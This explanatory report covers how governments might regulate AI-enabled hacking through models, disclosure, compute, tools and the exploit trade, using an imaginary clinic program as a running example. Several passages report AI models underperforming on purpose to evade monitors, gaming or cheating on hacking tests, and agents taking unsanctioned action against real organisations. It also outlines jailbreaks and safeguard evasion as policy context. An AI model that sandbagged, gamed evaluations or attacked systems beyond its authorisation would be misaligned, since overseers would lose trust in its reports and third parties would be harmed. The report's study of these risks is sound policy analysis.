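# What rules on AI-enabled hacking should regulate: models, disclosure, computing power, hacking tools or the exploit trade

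## How an AI-assisted attack comes about, and where a rule can act on it

AI-enabled hacking is the use of AI models to find software flaws and break into computers through them. Software makers and security firms use the same models to find flaws and repair them. Governments are now deciding how to regulate AI-enabled hacking. A rule can control the models, what companies must report (disclosure), the computing power behind the models, hacking tools, or the trade in working attacks. Each of these is called a regulatory target.

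By December 2026 the strongest models can break into a well-defended test network without human help. In a British government study, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts, although the testers had planted no way in. The median cost was $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

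### One flaw, from the chips to the fix

Suppose several hundred clinics run Letterbox, an imaginary free program that lets patients download their letters over the web. When a patient clicks a link containing a file name, Letterbox fetches that file from a folder of letters. But it doesn't check that the file is in that folder, so someone who types in a file name that points outside it can get other files, including one that holds the administrator's password. This common mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security.

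The attack starts long before anyone looks at Letterbox, when an AI developer trains a model. The developer runs thousands of connected, specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well at text, code and other tasks. The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. None of the training has to be about hacking. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress from the head of an association of six large AI developers, described the models that do best at hacking as general-purpose ones. A model that reads code well enough to repair it can usually also notice a missing check.

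Next the attacker needs access to the model. If the developer keeps it on its own computers, the attacker sends requests over the internet like any other customer. The developer can close accounts, train the model to refuse, or run a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The attacker can try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by posing as one of Letterbox's authors. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that the model doesn't refuse still have to get past the classifiers.

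None of that control exists for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards from such models. Meserole warned Congress about a related risk, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer releases it openly, attackers can use those abilities without interference.

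A model alone produces only text. To attack Letterbox, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to check its results. The harness downloads Letterbox's source code, sets up a copy of the program on the attacker's own machine, runs the commands that the model proposes and feeds the results back to the model. The attacker does not have to write the harness. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers in the autumn combined cheap open models, or access from illegal resellers, with frameworks designed for red teaming, in which experts test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

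The model reads the code, finds that nothing checks the file name, and proposes a test. In the test, the copy of Letterbox returns a file from outside the folder, which confirms the flaw. Letterbox's developers don't know about the flaw, so no fix exists, which makes it a zero-day. AI companies watch for this step in particular. The Frontier Model Forum, Meserole's association, surveyed its members' safety policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

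To open a clinic's records, an attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something the system's owner did not allow. For Letterbox, the exploit is a short script that fetches the settings file, picks out the password and logs in. Exploits for better-defended software are much harder to write, and one is often not enough. Irregular, an outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a memory flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran code inside it. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to reach the rest of the computer.

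Whoever holds the Letterbox script can use it, publish it or sell it, perhaps to an exploit broker, who buys exploits from researchers and sells them to governments or others. An honest finder would tell Letterbox's authors about the flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Once the script exists, someone who has never used an AI model can run it, so an AI company can't stop them by refusing to help.

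To break in, the attacker then scans the internet for clinics that run Letterbox, runs the script against each of them, logs in as administrator and looks for a path from there to the patient records, to copy them or lock them for ransom. A model in a harness can also do this work, on many clinics at once. Meserole expects this automation to hit small, poorly funded operators hard, because skilled attackers used to consider them not worth the effort.

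Eventually Letterbox's developers hear of the flaw, add the missing check and release a new version. Attackers can still exploit the flaw, which is now an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public, often with a fix that many users have not installed. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, see which line changed and work backwards to an exploit. Models are good at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model's training data might have included the answers, the company built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. The model did far better than its predecessor on that test, and it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. The fix protects each clinic only once it is installed there, and clinics that put it off may be in more danger after its release than before.

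### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

Suppose instead that one of Letterbox's developers is the first person to point a model at the code. The developer types the same request, perhaps word for word, into the same harness, and the model finds the same missing check. The ability to find flaws is dual use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. Nobody can repair a flaw without finding it first, so a safeguard that keeps a model from finding flaws also blocks the repair.

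Applying the rule one step later, to the exploit, has limited benefit because maintainers also want proof that a reported flaw is real and need something to test the fix against. The two cases differ only when somebody runs the script against a clinic that has not agreed to it. Consent depends on people and contracts, not on the code, and a model usually cannot verify it from the request.

Developers of hosted models already face the problem that safeguards against attackers can also obstruct legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on GPT-6 Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that governments face the same dilemma, because helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart and overly aggressive safeguards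 can hamper defenders.

Equal access would not put attackers and defenders on equal terms, either. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Which effect is greater depends a good deal on what happens after a flaw is found. Letterbox's developers must write a fix that does not lock patients out of their letters, and then several hundred clinics must install it, while an attacker needs only one clinic that has not. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason, according to Bengio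 and colleagues, is that critical sectors need tools of proven reliability and AI tools have no standard quality checks, while attackers do not care about such proof.

A regulator acting early in the chain has few companies to regulate, but nearly everything they sell goes to people with no bad intent. It is much clearer who means harm towards the end of the chain, but the attacker already has the script by then.

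### Five targets and their triggers

The five regulatory targets sit at different points of the Letterbox attack.

| Target | Where it touches the attack | Who would bear the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | The chips, and the training run | Chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers |
| Models | The release of the model, its safeguards, and who gets access | AI developers |
| Disclosure | Reports on what the model can do and on its misuse; reports of the flaw to those who can fix it | AI developers, software makers, finders of flaws |
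| Hacking tools | The harness, and the scanner that locates the clinics | Toolmakers, exporters, sites that host code |
| The exploit trade | The sale or publication of the script | Researchers, brokers, buyers |

The table leaves out the break-in itself because that is already a crime in most countries. The rules considered here are meant to act before the break-in or to shorten the time in which it can succeed. The harness is hard to classify. It is a tool, but much of what looks like a model's hacking ability may come from it, so a rule about models can fail to cover it.

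A rule also needs a trigger, the measurable fact that brings someone under it. The trigger can differ from the target, and people who argue about "compute rules" often confuse the two. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which uses the amount of computing in a model's training to help decide which models face extra duties. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* adds heavier duties: to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from theft or tampering. Hacking was among the many risks legislators had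 in mind, and *Recital 110* mentions the ways a model could help someone discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

Those two articles use computation to determine when their rules apply to a model, but they don't limit how much computation a developer may use. Their target is the model, whereas a restriction on who may buy advanced chips targets computing power. A rule can also target models without referring to computation. For example, the US executive order of June 2, 2026 covers models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

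A rule with a bad trigger may still have the right target. A small model that is good at code could find the hole in Letterbox and stay far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while a much larger model that is bad at code would exceed it. Lawmakers can fix the trigger without giving up on regulating models. The Act already provides two ways to do this. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

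### Five questions to put to every target

1. Can anyone measure the trigger? Training computation is the easiest to count, as the Frontier Model Forum says, but more of it does not always mean more risk. Hacking ability is closer to what worries people and harder to test. Harder still is uplift, what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond tools that are already available. Ordinary scanners have long looked for mistakes like the one in Letterbox, so a model that finds it may add very little. Several developers promise to act when uplift becomes "significant", and their own association concedes that the word has no agreed meaning.

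2. Who bears the duty, and can that party comply? A company that hosts a model can watch requests and shut off a customer. One that has published a model's parameters cannot call them back. And if the law gives Letterbox's authors two weeks to repair any flaw, it matters whether they are a company or two volunteers with day jobs.

3. Does the rule reach attackers who ignore it? A ransomware gang will not apply for a licence. A rule can still hurt the gang through some law-abiding party on which it depends. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that calls on an AI company's model while it runs, and that stops working properly once the company suspends the account. A gang with a downloaded model and a free harness depends on no such party.

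4. What does it cost defenders? The cost may be a refused request, a week's wait for approval, or a researcher who decides that publishing a tool is not worth the legal risk. Such losses are easy to overlook, because nobody counts the flaws that a defender would have found.

5. How long does it last as the technology spreads? If only three companies have a model that can find the Letterbox flaw, a rule that binds those three does a lot. Once an open-weight model can do the same, it does little. A temporary rule can still be worth having, provided that the clinics install the fix in the meantime.

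## Testing a model's hacking ability before release

To regulate models by how dangerous they are rather than by size, a government has to find out what each one can do. Testers usually give the model a target and see whether it breaks in. The target may be a puzzle, a real program or a simulated company network, and the same score can indicate quite different abilities depending on which is used.

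### Puzzles, real programs and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers hide a string of text, called the flag, behind a security flaw, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. A puzzle built on the Letterbox flaw would put the flag in a file outside the letters folder. Such puzzles are easy to score, and the testers know that a solution exists because they put the flaw there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level one. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

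Each puzzle tests only one skill, though, and puzzles become too easy as models improve. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a set of self-contained tasks, six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the set could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because they had become too easy.

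Benchmarks of real vulnerabilities last longer. ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score, uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the later fix, a short description and debugging tools, and has to write an exploit. Sixteen automatic checks track how far it gets, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks for that flaw. This scoring is generous, because a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would earn full marks on about 83% of the flaws.

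In OpenAI's own run of ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra once failed to write a working exploit for the flaw it was given, which was catalogued in 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and earned credit by exploiting that one instead. Because the model relied on a flaw it remembered, this success is weak evidence that it can find unpublished ones.

The testing company Irregular tries to get round this by using current phones, databases and browsers, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. In the tests described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every model has the same starting position, tools and goal, such as reading a file that an app has no permission to open. The model chooses how to reach the goal, and a hidden flag confirms success. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

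The drawback is that Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is, and its predictions are rough. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard but only 30% of those labelled Medium. The targets also change as their makers repair them and as old flaws become public. Irregular therefore warns against comparing one model's result from June with another's from September, even on the same version of the test. That makes the test awkward to use for a legal threshold, which is supposed to mean the same thing all year.

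AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can keep an attack going, which puzzles and single programs don't show. It is a simulated company network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before.

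These simulations start with the attacker already inside the network. AISI notes that they also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI has since made its tests harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 break-ins were on a better-defended network.

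### How little ten attempts can show

Suppose a model has some fixed chance *p* of completing the network on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Testers see *s* successes in *n* attempts and want to know which values of *p* are compatible with that. One standard answer, the 95% Wilson interval, keeps every *p* for which

|*s*/*n* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the values that pass run from about 11% to 60%. For 2 in 10 they run from about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for the results above gives:

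| Model and test | Successes | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones", April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones", May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones", May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, better-defended network | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 11% to 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 32% to 45% |

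If a law covered any model able to complete "The Last Ones" at least a quarter of the time, a model with three successes in ten attempts would be covered and a model with two would not, even though the intervals for their success rates overlap almost entirely and one lucky run could account for the difference. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally good versions with nine successes in twenty attempts between them would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version's completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence.

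More attempts would help. Testers need about 290 attempts per model to tell a true rate of 20% from one of 30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, that comes to about $49,000, which is little money for a frontier developer or a government. But however many attempts testers make on one network, the interval reflects only random variation between runs. The model might be good at that network and bad at most others, and testers can find out only by building more networks and testing it on them.

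A threshold based on the success rate may be the wrong approach. An attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of getting in at least once if the model's true success rate is 20%, and a 97% chance if it is 30%, so the two models are nearly equally useful to the attacker. Attackers can't always retry so freely, since a failed attempt may alert the victim, but regulators could still reasonably base a rule on whether the model succeeds at least once within a stated budget.

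### The American order and its unpublished framework

The US government chose a test of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Section 3 of the June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

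The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before this first limited release, the public may wait longer. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026), a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and calls the cut a good one because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

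Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market.

The administration completed the framework in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, and CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10. Axios learned that, under one provision, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. A source told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. A Chinese developer can publish a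 model without taking part.

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article published on the legal site Lawfare on October 13. His open questions include which models the system covers, who may see the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose institute needs access to American models to test them.

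Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the export controls of June 12, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company had planned an open launch and said it was holding back at the government's request. On July 8 the press reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. Conner infers that a company that has watched the government pull a rival's models can't treat the next request as optional. In his view, the system works like a licence if the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does.

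That is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6, though the delay was only twelve days and OpenAI had agreed to it. These events all came before August, so they can't show how the framework itself operates. Conner's argument is stronger on procedure. An ordinary licensing law has published standards, deadlines and a right to go to court, and a company that gives way to an informal request has none of them. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, made a similar complaint within a week of the order, which he thinks rests on broad executive discretion and sidesteps ordinary rulemaking. Conner does not deny that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and judicial review.

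### Binding duties in Europe, and bills in Congress

The European Union, by contrast, places legal duties on developers but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The AI Act requires testing and risk reduction, and a code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code is optional, but the Act's duties also apply to developers who don't sign. The code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

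However, the developer runs most of the tests and initially decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A European regulator who disagrees will usually act after the model is released, which is too late if the model is open-weight.

Proposals in Congress have become stricter during 2026. Conner sees the AI Kill Switch Act of July as an early attempt at some of the powers and limits he wants. By early December there were three more detailed bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

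| Rule or proposal | Who tests | What happens before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order | NSA and other agencies, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days of government access |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | Tests and risk reduction, but no approval |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer must get approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
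| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, which lends some support to Conner's description of that practice. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, and it would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to outsiders. Its weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, most of the rest would take effect only after 18 months. Eighteen months before these bills appeared, models had only just become able to solve AISI's expert-level puzzles.

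The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests properly and reported them honestly, which would be useful under any of these bills. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than most of this in November, when he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to stop risky training. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders write the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators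 that a new company could not. Whether the plan would protect Anthropic depends mostly on which models it covers. A rule that covers only models above a high threshold of hacking ability leaves most small developers alone and applies first to Anthropic and its nearest rivals.

### Secret thresholds, hidden ability and internal use

A developer can't plan for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it evenly. Public scores don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, though Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects above all that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which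 models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It adds that "trusted partner" has no published criteria, although trusted partners get early access to the most capable models.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because models learn the answers once test questions are public, as GPT-6 Astra evidently did with ExploitBench. But a government can hide the questions and still publish the number of attempts, the budget, the kinds of target and the way to contest a result. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the classified tests and adding a public screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers at least know when they are under review. The Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and have the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners.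 It accepts that another layer takes time, but these centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and the developers they would assess don't fund them.

The technical objection is harder to answer. A determined attacker may get more out of a model than a test did under its particular conditions. Results depend heavily on how long the model may work. AISI capped its self-contained tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to keep results comparable over the years. It allowed 100 million on its simulated networks and expects that scores there would have kept rising beyond that. Better software around the model can also raise scores. A model may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when its testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

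Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a model that reaches the flag through a shortcut in the test has not shown that it can break into anything else. The tests also lack defenders, which makes success easier. Evaluators therefore need to inspect a high score before treating it as proof of hacking ability, though a low score still doesn't prove that a model is safe.

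A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of ability it fears and testing again as methods improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested in the spring improved faster than that. A threshold set at half the feared task length would therefore give less than five months' warning. That is long enough to write a fix for Letterbox and install it at most clinics, but too short to pass a law.

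The last objection is that a rule tied to release starts too late. Under the American order, a developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before asking the government anything. The European Act has a similar gap. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Yet an unreleased model can do harm if it escapes its testers' control or someone steals it.

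OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that earlier controls are possible but currently depend largely on the company. Its own policy requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of hacking ability, for example if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting one on August 28. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. No outside authority ordered these measures, and OpenAI decided when the work was safe to resume.

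The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment as well as before release. Companies could object that a model in training changes constantly and that nobody can run the full set of tests on every version. A workable rule would specify when a test is required, such as when ordinary employees first use the model or when training computation rises by a large amount. The difference between the April and May versions of Mythos Preview suggests that a model's name is a poor guide to whether it needs a new test.

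Earlier testing carries its own risk, because a hacking test gives the model tools and tells it to attack. In a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low instead of very low and cites recent incidents in hacking evaluations as the reason for its greater uncertainty. A law that requires tests on unfinished models should also specify how securely testers must contain them.

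## Restricting what a model will do and who may use it

A developer whose model proves good at hacking can restrict its use without keeping it in-house. It can block some requests, and it can give a less restricted version to people whose identity and work it has checked. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic did both with a single model. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and to a small group of organisations that defend important software as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed its own restriction, and both versions went offline worldwide.

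### Four kinds of request and a safety margin

Safeguard classifiers do most of the blocking. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained them to sort requests about hacking into four categories, and it has published examples of each. Applied to Letterbox, the categories would work roughly like this:

| Category | A request about Letterbox | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Encrypt a clinic's records and demand a ransom | Block it |
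| High-risk dual use | Write a script that exploits the flaw | Block it, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Find the missing check, which other models can also find | Often allow it, but block a large share |
| Benign | Add the missing check after someone has reported it | Allow it |

Some prohibited requests have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could evade detection, but Anthropic blocks help with this because attackers gain far more from it. The high-risk category covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems.

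Searching for flaws can fall into either dual-use category. Anthropic counts the search as low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and as high-risk if only top experts could. The same request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier may also have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result of the margin, the classifiers block some of defenders' legitimate work, but someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak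 gets past the margin and unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and it doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant. It therefore keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse that the classifiers missed.

### Access for vetted defenders

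In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public, to a small first group of defenders. The group included companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. By June the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a few hundred clinics running Letterbox would affect far fewer.

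OpenAI took a more open approach with GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) notes that the company released it to every customer who wanted it and relied on safeguards to stop misuse. Defenders who verify their identity get looser safeguards through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. It is meant to refuse fewer requests than the ordinary model, rather than to be much better at hacking.

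OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a published flaw in a common web framework. When asked for an exploit, the default model refuses and offers to write a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. The trusted-access version writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, that version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. The request doesn't show who owns the website, so OpenAI relies on vetting the user beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

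Anthropic has since moved closer to this model. In October it replaced a single level of access for security professionals with three, and it moved Glasswing's members into the top one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers |
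| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, with up to 75 approved users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 approved users |

Individuals must show a government identity document, and red teams need evidence such as security certificates or past test reports. Anthropic aims to decide on first-tier applications in two days and second-tier applications in two weeks, though the second tier has taken longer. It reviews every third-tier application with the US government.

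Vetting like this makes stolen accounts more valuable, because an attacker who couldn't pass the checks can take over the account of someone who did. Both companies therefore require phishing-resistant logins, at least for their more permissive access. Vetting also can't stop an approved tester from attacking a system without permission, though the company knows whom to report.

### The case for government backing

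Under these programmes, private companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The government already had some informal say. According to Uren, the press reported in the spring that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 companies, even though GPT-5.5 was on general sale.

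The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants governments to support such programmes openly, an idea it calls differential access. In *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, IAPS shares the NCSC's concern that attackers can adopt AI more freely than defenders, and it worries most about hospitals, utilities and government agencies. It recommends that developers promote low-risk abilities to everyone and manage access to medium-risk ones, giving important defenders priority. Developers should by default deny access to abilities comparable to those of a national intelligence service, except to a few selected defenders.

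IAPS wants the government to provide technical guidance and standard tests of hacking ability, fund defensive research, and reward developers who serve important defenders. It doesn't ask officials to approve each user, but it does ask for grants, training and direct services for those who would struggle to use the tools. This last request may matter most, because a clinic with no security staff needs an updated Letterbox and someone to install it, and would gain little from permission to use Mythos.

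Government money and standards would make access depend less on whom a company favors, but they would also give officials influence over the companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a government can use safety restrictions for political ends, and recommends examining whether they concentrate power as well as whether they are technically sound. Even the strictest of IAPS's three approaches would still give some defenders access, which the Commerce Department's action in June did not.

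### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

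The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that a particular export immediately needs a licence. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

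Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

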